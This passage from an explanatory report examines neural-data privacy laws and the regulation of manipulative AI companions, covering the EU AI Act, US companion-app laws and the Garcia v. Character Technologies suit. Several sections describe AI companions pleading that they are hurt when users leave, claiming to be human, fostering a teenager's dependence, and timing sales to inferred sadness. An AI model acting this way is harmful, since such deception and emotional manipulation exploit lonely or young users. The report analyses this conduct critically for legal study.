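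The states also give people different powers. Companies in Colorado and Connecticut generally need consent before they process sensitive data. Californians can instead tell a business to limit its use of such data, but only if the business uses the data to infer something about them. This sensible restriction means that California's law already depends partly on how a business uses the data.

None of the four definitions covers a mental state that software infers from typing, shopping or tone of voice, but some related privacy rules do. Colorado's privacy regulations treat an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to indicate a mental health condition, whatever data it came from. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that an algorithm derives from data unrelated to health. These rules therefore protect a person who confides in an AI companion more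 than any of the neural data laws do.

Yaeger (2026) examines a framework for neural privacy in Minnesota and proposes strengthening it with technical standards and stricter consent requirements, but warns of constitutional barriers.

There is no federal equivalent. In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to study neural data and recommend rules. The bill would not itself restrict companies. To account for the problem of definition, the study would include other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and does not appear to have gone further. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

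Until then, Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, but only case by case, and it cannot directly regulate medical devices.

### UNESCO's four practices

UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology covers both neural data and bodily measurements that can reveal mental states. UNESCO calls these measurements "indirect neural data", according to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), which gives eye tracking and the analysis of facial expressions as examples. Typed words are not among the examples, although they can reveal at least as much.

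Unlike the American definitions, the Recommendation also deals directly with influence. It addresses nudging, neuromarketing, marketing to people while they sleep, and recommender systems that manipulate people.

A recommender system chooses what a person sees next, such as a video or a product. If it could read a viewer's brain activity, it could learn which videos hold her attention when she is too tired to stop. Control over her brain data would protect her well, because the system would need her recordings to learn this, and she could refuse to provide them and still watch videos.

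Nudging is harder to regulate because some nudges are wanted. The student bought her headband to alert her when she stops paying attention, and that alert is a nudge. A rule against all nudging with neural data would ban the helpful alert along with the badly timed offer, so regulators would have to consider whose aim the nudge serves and whether she agreed to it.

Neuromarketing firms test an advertisement by measuring the brain responses of volunteers, who consent and may be well paid. A law on neural data can let these volunteers refuse collection of their data, or correct or delete it. It doesn't protect the millions of people who then see the advertisement, because they have given the company no data, even though they are probably the ones wronged if the advertisement wrongs anyone.

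In 2021 the brewer Molson Coors invited people to watch a short film and play a soundtrack overnight in the hope that they would dream about its beer. A company using one of the sleep headbands already on sale could time the sound better than Coors could. The sleeper cannot notice or question the sound, much like Lucien when his housemate plays him the buzzing lamp. An ordinary bedside speaker could do the same thing less precisely without recording anything, and the practice would still be objectionable because the customer is asleep.

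The Recommendation is not binding. Stanford Law School regards it as a shared baseline that encourages countries to reform their own laws, but sees its emphasis on informed consent as a weakness. Software that infers mental states produces probabilities that people may not fully understand. A wearer can agree to let a company record her brain activity without knowing that it will score her as 70% likely to be lonely.

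### One mood, two sources

Suppose a woman feels low after a quarrel with her sister. Her relaxation headset classifies her brain activity as "low mood". She also tells her AI companion that nobody would notice if she stayed at home all week, and its software classifies her mood as low from her words. The same company owns both products, and whichever one detects her mood offers her a year's subscription that evening, when she is most likely to accept.

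| Law or standard | Mood inferred from the headset | Mood inferred from the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Protected as information from brain activity | Uncertain, though general rights to privacy and integrity apply |
| Colorado | Sensitive if it indicates a mental health condition | The same |
| California | Probably sensitive | Personal information, but sensitive only if it concerns her health |
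| Montana's neural data law | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Probably sensitive | Sensitive only if it reveals a mental health condition |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Covered, but not binding | Probably not covered |

In most of these places, the law protects the headset's inference more than the companion's. The companion's is probably more accurate, since the woman has told the companion roughly what is wrong.

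Ienca and Andorno point out that people cannot filter their brainwaves. That is a good reason for special rules about recordings, but a weaker reason for treating the two conclusions differently, because choosing to tell her companion about her evening did not mean choosing to tell the company when to sell her something.

Colorado comes closest to treating the two alike, because its rules on inferences depend on what the company uses them to indicate. Even there, protection depends heavily on the term "mental health condition", which covers depression but not feeling low after a quarrel. A company that labelled her "receptive to offers" instead of "depressed" would have a fair chance of avoiding the rule while doing the same thing.

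Better definitions would fix that, but they would not necessarily stop the offer. Under most of these laws, a company may use sensitive data if the user consents, and the woman probably ticked a box about personalisation when she signed up. She would have a stronger case if the law required a separate consent that stated the purpose, as the Chilean court did for research. Few people would agree to a request that said "We will estimate when you are sad and offer you subscriptions then."

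Other kinds of influence need no personal data. If the woman erased her companion's memory every night, it could still tell her that it hurts when she leaves, much like the pleading messages that the apps audited by De Freitas and colleagues sent to new users. A brain stimulator that delivers a fixed current records nothing, though it acts on the mind far more directly than a headset does. Control over data protects her best from influence that depends on information about her in particular, such as the timed offer.

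### Where data comes from and what people do with it

José Muñoz, who wrote the piece in The Transmitter and contributed to a brief in support of Girardi, wants laws to regulate brain data by how it is used rather than where it comes from, partly because he worries about the effect on science. Definitions of neural data differ from state to state, so a laboratory that shares recordings across the country has to work out which ones count in each state, even if it only wants to study how vision works. Muñoz thinks rules about use would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they hold.

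The Girardi judgment partly supports him. The court relied on a constitutional clause about brain activity, which is a rule about where data comes from, but its main complaint about Emotiv's handling of the data was that the company used it for research customers had not approved. The judgment is less reassuring for researchers, because the new use the court objected to was scientific research.

Regulators have reached similar views for practical reasons. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Defining neurodata and neurotechnology* that whether neurodata belongs to the most protected category of personal data will in many cases depend on why it is processed, not on the technology. For an October 2026 paper on neurodata governance, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural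 data governance issues* reports that the firms collected and made money from data in such different ways that an OECD analyst thought a single set of rules was unlikely to work. The firms distinguished "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions, from the physiological data behind it, and a law could make the same distinction.

The OECD study also found that the firms dealt with medical device regulators but that almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen firms are too few to represent the industry, but if the finding is typical, data protection officials barely know the companies they are meant to regulate. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the NeuroRights Foundation, found this mismatch the most interesting part of the report. Unlike Muñoz, he concludes that the law should treat neural data, and inferences from it, as sensitive from the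 start.

There is a good case for Genser's caution. An inspector can easily establish that a headset records brain activity, but she may need access to a company's code and internal messages to find out what the recordings are for. Their use may also change. A firm may collect recordings for meditation exercises and, after a change of owner, find that they predict who will pay for a premium service. A rule about use then works only if somebody notices the change. Better decoders may also reveal things in an old recording that nobody could have inferred when the customer made it. These risks don't arise if the company never made the recording or has already deleted it.

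But the argument applies to raw recordings much more than to conclusions. Once a company has decided that the woman is low, it makes no difference to her whether it learned this from a sensor or from her words. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, therefore want to protect people from inferences about their minds across all technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants and would benefit if the law did not single out its products, but their argument is still sound. Solove goes further and says that the regulation of personal data needs a radical rethink, because bodily and other non-neural data reveal so much about mental activity.

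The two approaches can work together. Limits on collecting and keeping brain recordings would guard against uses that nobody has thought of yet, and limits on exploiting mental states would apply to both headsets and AI companions. A California bill to restrict how employers use brain data combines the two in a small way. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported in August that the bill had passed the state Assembly and most of the remaining stages. Workers are a good place to start, since someone who could lose her job would find it hard to refuse a headband. However, a rule that covers only brain data would still let her employer estimate her mood from her emails.

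### Brain signals in court

Police in India have used a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling since the 2000s. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing a person to take a related brain-wave test breached the protection against self-incrimination, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). Suspects may still agree to testing, and some ask for it, hoping to clear their names.

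In a report to the General Assembly (A/81/351, 27 August 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit any compulsory use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including for lie detection, prediction, attempts to decode thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation (altering the activity of the nervous system). He also recommends prohibiting states from using neurotechnology for social control. The recommendations are not binding, and they cover changes to the mind as well as access to it.

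Guterres does not trust consent much in this setting because, for example, a prisoner who hopes for parole has a strong reason to agree to whatever an official suggests. The report would require that the person can withdraw consent and has an independent lawyer, and that the consent is shown to be real under the highest standard of proof. It would also require independent scientific review of any brain evidence, because a court could treat a weak signal as a direct sign of guilt and convict someone.

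Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) relays the report's warning that governments could also obtain recordings from consumer gaming or wellness headsets and use them in legal proceedings. Guterres wants neural data to have the highest level of legal protection, with limits on its sale, storage and reuse. The example of the woman's mood shows a gap here too. If detectives wanted to know how she felt about her sister on the night of the quarrel, they would probably learn more from her conversations with her companion than from her brainwaves, and a ban on compulsory neurotechnology would not keep those conversations out of court.

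### From data to infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks an approach centred on individuals' data is too narrow. Its September 2026 statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, is about "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that together let companies collect brain data and use it to build and run AI systems. The group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape their users' thoughts and preferences.

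Emotiv had to erase Girardi's recordings, but if a company has already trained a model on thousands of people's brain activity, erasing one person's recordings removes very little of what the model learned. The company can then use the model on people who never contributed to it, just as it can show them an advertisement tested on volunteers. Even if every contributor properly consented, the people the model is used on have no say.

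The group instead proposes a systemic approach that spans many areas of regulation, in proportion to what the technology can do now and may plausibly do later. This is harder to enforce than a right over data. A court can order a company to delete one man's recordings and check whether it has obeyed, but an approach based on "infrastructure" gives nobody in particular a duty. To help the woman with the headset, the approach would have to produce specific rules about what companies may do with an estimate of someone's state of mind, such as a ban on using signs of distress to time a sale. The EU's ban on certain manipulative AI practices already takes this form, since it applies whether or not a system uses brain data.

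## Laws and lawsuits against manipulation

The EU bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. American states have passed narrower rules for companion apps, and bereaved parents have sued the companies that run them. The main dispute is whether law can limit a harmful influence without censoring speech. This hardly arises for brain stimulators, since freedom of speech has never included a right to electrically stimulate another person's brain, but it does arise for companion apps, which influence users through words.

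### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect
- they do so by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have
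- the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition with examples. They do not bind the courts, but regulators will probably follow them. The Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

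A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. The Commission's example for neurotechnology is a game that players control with a brain-sensing headset. The game's AI secretly trains a player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details, in the neural data. The Commission adds that the ban does not affect brain-computer interfaces in general, as long as their makers design them safely and respect users' privacy and autonomy.

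On the Commission's reading, the ban covers hidden manipulative techniques and also influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. The Commission does not take the word "purposefully" to require a person who intends the manipulation, so the ban can still apply if a system learned to manipulate from its training data or because human raters scored manipulative replies highly. The provider has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that deliberately avoided finding out how its AI companion keeps people talking would struggle to use that defence.

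The idea of distorted behaviour comes from EU consumer law, under which regulators consider how a practice would affect an average consumer. That standard suits AI companions badly, because someone who has confided in one every night for a year may find it much harder than an average adult would to close the app after a plea to stay. The Commission therefore lets regulators consider a specific individual where the manipulation is highly personalised.

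Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. It may be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission says a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. It also says that a companion app whose human-like manner makes it more appealing and keeps people more engaged is outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

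Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It bans AI systems that exploit that vulnerability and distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Nobody has to prove that the system impaired an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and temporary unemployment may. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a). This exclusion is odd for AI companions, because loneliness is probably the weakness they are best placed to exploit.

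### A goodbye and a timed offer

Suppose a man in Lisbon has an AI companion that tells him every night that it hurts when he leaves. This claim is probably a deceptive technique, because it misleads him about whether the system has feelings. Labelling the companion as an AI would not necessarily protect the company, since the European Commission accepts that deception can work despite such a label.

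A regulator would need evidence that the plea distorts his behaviour. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a claim to be hurt kept people for only about 26 extra seconds on average, so the regulator would have to show that this man, or attached users like him, regularly stay much longer. It could then argue that he cannot make an informed decision about leaving while he believes his companion will suffer. The company would reply that he knew what time it was and when he had to get up.

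The case would most likely fail on the harm requirement, because losing half an hour's sleep is a short-term and reversible effect. But the Commission notes that such effects may be significant if they occur frequently, and it lists insomnia among the possible results of addictive design. Losing sleep this way for a year might therefore count as significant harm, particularly if it made him ill.

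A regulator would have a much better case if the user were 13. Article 5(1)(b) would apply, so nobody would have to prove that the plea impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a human-like system that simulates emotion with children, fosters an unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they stay. The Commission also recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

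The Commission illustrates manipulation with nearly the same case as the student's timed offer: a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But a student who overpays for a headband upgrade has probably not suffered significant harm. If so, the offer does not meet the harm condition, and Article 5(1)(a) permits an influence that nearly every camp objects to.

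Two other rules may help the student. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, though it covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and does not require any harm. In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, Elizalde Carranza examines this ban as one of four that might apply to neurotechnology. The ban could protect the student if her school used the headband to tell whether she was bored, but perhaps not if she had bought it herself to study at home.

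The Centre for Future Generations objects to standards that wait for a clinical diagnosis, because emotional dependence can do harm for months before anyone could diagnose a disorder. Depression also has many causes, so a company can always point to another one. The think tank would prefer regulators to show that a particular feature acts on a known risk. For example, they could show that pleas to stay kept users who had decided to leave, which is far easier than proving that the pleas made a particular user ill. However, a lower threshold might also catch harmless ways of holding attention, such as ending a story on a cliffhanger.

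### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments kept the existing prohibitions and added two, which took effect on 2 December. The new prohibitions cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break them unintentionally if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI companions that plead with users, although a manipulative sentence is much harder to recognise than a sexual image.

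The amendments also strengthened the EU's AI Office. Outside certain sectors, it is now solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It would presumably supervise Meta's AI characters, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that built its companion on another company's model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the enforcement system highly fragmented and decentralised.

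Enforcement has barely begun. In September, Denmark's digital regulator announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had completed its first checks for prohibited AI practices, with telemarketing among the industries it examined. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a dispute that arose from incidents at AI laboratories. No regulator appears to have applied the ban on manipulation to an AI companion yet. Italy has fined Replika €5 million, but under data protection law, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

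The EU has gone further with social media. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services. The Centre for Future Generations regards this as the first time regulators have applied that law's systemic-risk duties to mental health.

### What companion laws require

Most laws on AI companions avoid defining manipulation. In October 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. New York's law took effect in November 2025. China's internet regulator proposed more ambitious measures on human-like AI in December 2025. The table compares the two American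 laws with the Chinese proposal.

| Requirement | California's SB 243 | New York's law | China's December 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the companion is an AI | Where a reasonable person might think it was human, and always to known minors | At the start and every three hours of continued use | To all users, with extra reminders for those who seem over-reliant |
| Respond to a crisis | Protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with referral to crisis services | Protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with referral to crisis services | A human takes over if a user threatens suicide or self-harm |
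| Suggest breaks | Every three hours, for known minors | No | After two hours of continuous use |
| Limit dependence | No | No | No designing for dependence, and an easy way to leave |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | Attorney general | Government regulators |

Mills lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 alongside the California and New York laws as a constraint on AI companion companies. Mills considers California's right to sue especially important because users do not have to wait for a regulator to act.

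Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI is the most popular requirement, but it is probably the least useful against manipulation. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast on AI companions, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that almost all users realise they are talking to an AI. Knowing this does not stop them from responding to it socially. A user who has read the notice may also still believe that the AI is hurt when he leaves.

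Crisis protocols address a more urgent danger, and few people object to giving a suicidal user a helpline number. But they apply when a user talks about harming himself, not when he simply says goodbye. Someone who talks for an hour every evening also wouldn't see a reminder that appears after three hours, even if the companion regularly persuaded him to stay for half of that hour.

An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that provision. The Chinese proposal has a similar provision, which would forbid companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal, and from using what it calls emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. A guilt trip at bedtime might be such a trap. The proposal would also forbid a companion from preventing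 a user from leaving. That rule might protect users less than it appears to, because the pleas in the farewell experiment delayed participants even though they could leave with a single click.

Those provisions address the influence itself, but they appear alongside bans on content that harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours. A government with the power to decide which emotional appeals are traps could use that power against appeals it dislikes for other reasons. This is one reason American legislators have found disclosure requirements easier to pass.

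### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to take as true at that stage. Sewell, she alleges, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters that imitated figures from *Game of Thrones*, and one asked him to stay loyal to it and ignore other women's interest in him. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without that character. He left his school basketball team and spent more time alone. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

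Garcia complained about how the company had built the app as well as what its characters said. The characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and many insisted they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages, and users could not exclude indecent content. She sued for negligence, defective product design, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other things.

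On 21 May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she rejected only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But it still had to show that a chatbot's output was speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how the two were alike.

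Conway relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out the company's expressive choice. If the company tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the model to determine which posts qualify, perhaps no human has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She did not rule out changing her mind, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

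Conway's reasoning about products was firmer. American courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, so readers cannot usually sue a publisher for selling a defective idea. But an app that delivers ideas can be a product. Conway cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design, not the information it contained. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

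The missing age check is clearly on the design side of that distinction. The characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify. A company can make its characters stutter without deciding what they will say, but when a character writes "Uhm", the word is also part of what it says. "It hurts when you leave" is harder still, because the objection is partly to its meaning.

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties had settled by October 2026. Garcia avoided a trial, but the case ended without a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other courts can find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

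### The free-speech objection

The company's lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. Families had previously sued over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and the First Amendment had protected both. The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed such claims, including some involving a minor's suicide, according to the American Enterprise Institute article *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

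The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, wanted an appeals court to review Conway's ruling immediately. It argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that whether a chatbot's output is speech has profound implications, because people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. If the output were not speech, a state that could ban chatbots from flattering teenagers could presumably ban them from criticising the governor just as easily.

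This is a strong objection to Conway's reasoning, especially because she accepted that the company could defend its users' rights. A listener's interest in a story does not depend on whether a human chose each word. Someone who writes a fantasy adventure with a chatbot receives ideas, characters and a plot, and contributes some of them himself. Barrett's question about who made an expressive choice matters much less if the right belongs to the user than if it belongs to the speaker.

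But calling the output speech would not settle every case. The US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, and people can sue for fraud even when the fraudster used only words. A companion that says it will be lonely unless the user buys a subscription is close to misleading advertising. Its plea for the user to stay up is less like advertising, because most of their conversation has nothing to do with a sale, and a judge might treat the plea as part of a fiction the user chose to join.

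A company also doesn't violate a user's right to receive speech by merely ceasing to deceive him. If he knows that the companion is a fictional character and asks it to play a jealous lover, a ban on the jealous lines would take away something he wants. If he instead believes that he is hurting the companion, the company can correct that belief without changing the story, although he may enjoy the story less afterwards.

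### Regulating design

Garcia best answered the objection by arguing that a court could hold the company responsible for its design without judging the characters' ideas. A jury accepted a similar argument about social media in March 2026, when it found Meta and YouTube negligent for addictive design. The Centre for Future Generations calls this the first verdict of its kind, though appeals were still pending when it wrote.

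The reply tends to work better for rules that an inspector could enforce without judging what the companion says.

| Rule | Can an inspector ignore the meaning of the words? | Would it stop the plea? |
|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | Yes | Only for children, if the company then changes what they see |
| Provide a button that closes the chat at once | Yes | No, because people can read the plea before they click |
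| Do not select replies for how long people stay after saying goodbye | Mostly, by examining training records | Often, but the model may have learned pleading elsewhere |
| Do not claim to be hurt when a user leaves | No | Yes |

The rule about selecting replies is the most promising of these for adults. It doesn't ban any particular wording, so a user can still ask for a clingy companion, and a novelist can still use the model to write one. It applies only to a company's decision to keep replies that delay users who want to leave. It would also be fairly practical to enforce, since companies such as Meta already record the metrics they use to choose between versions.

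Free-speech advocates could still object that choosing what to publish is itself protected. The Supreme Court has recognised that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. Newspapers test headlines and keep the ones that readers click on, and few people would want a government to forbid that. This objection would be serious if the rule covered every measure of engagement, but it is weaker if the rule covers only the moments after a goodbye, when the user has already made clear what he wants. Barrett's opinion also supports such a limited rule, because she suggested that the First Amendment may apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

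Companies might get around a narrow rule. A company barred from learning from users' goodbyes might instead learn to raise an intriguing subject five minutes earlier, before the user has thought of leaving. Legislators could extend the rule to the whole conversation, but it would then cover good jokes and interesting stories as well as pleas to stay, and the newspapers' objection would apply again.

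Ordinary rules against deception may be a better way to regulate an AI companion's claims about its own feelings. The regulator would have to show that the company led users to believe something false and profited from it, but would not need to decide which emotions a companion may discuss. Even this rule will be awkward for anyone who thinks some AI systems might have feelings, but a company could comply by telling users that nobody knows whether they do.

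### Other suits, and the users' chats

Many other suits followed Garcia's. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT's design had fostered his psychological dependence before he died by suicide. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion companies and mentions a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers.

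State officials can also sue, as Kentucky's attorney general did in January 2026, accusing Character Technologies of breaking consumer protection law. A state that sues over deceptive practices does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. It can also ask a court to order changes to the product for all users, whereas a family's settlement may bring money but leave the design unchanged.

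Plaintiffs who win a lawsuit may collect less if the company cannot pay. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it was looking for a buyer and had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which an American company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Its most valuable assets presumably included its users' conversations, which show what lonely people confide and which replies keep them talking.

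State attorneys general told the Delaware bankruptcy judge that the company should not sell this data until the court had addressed users' privacy and the protection of minors, as Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports. Garcia alleged that the app did not verify users' ages, so children's conversations may be hard to separate from adults'.

Adults could also be harmed if a sale included their conversations, because their confessions would belong to a company they never chose. By training its AI companions on those conversations, the new owner could learn how to keep people talking without writing a manipulative sentence itself.
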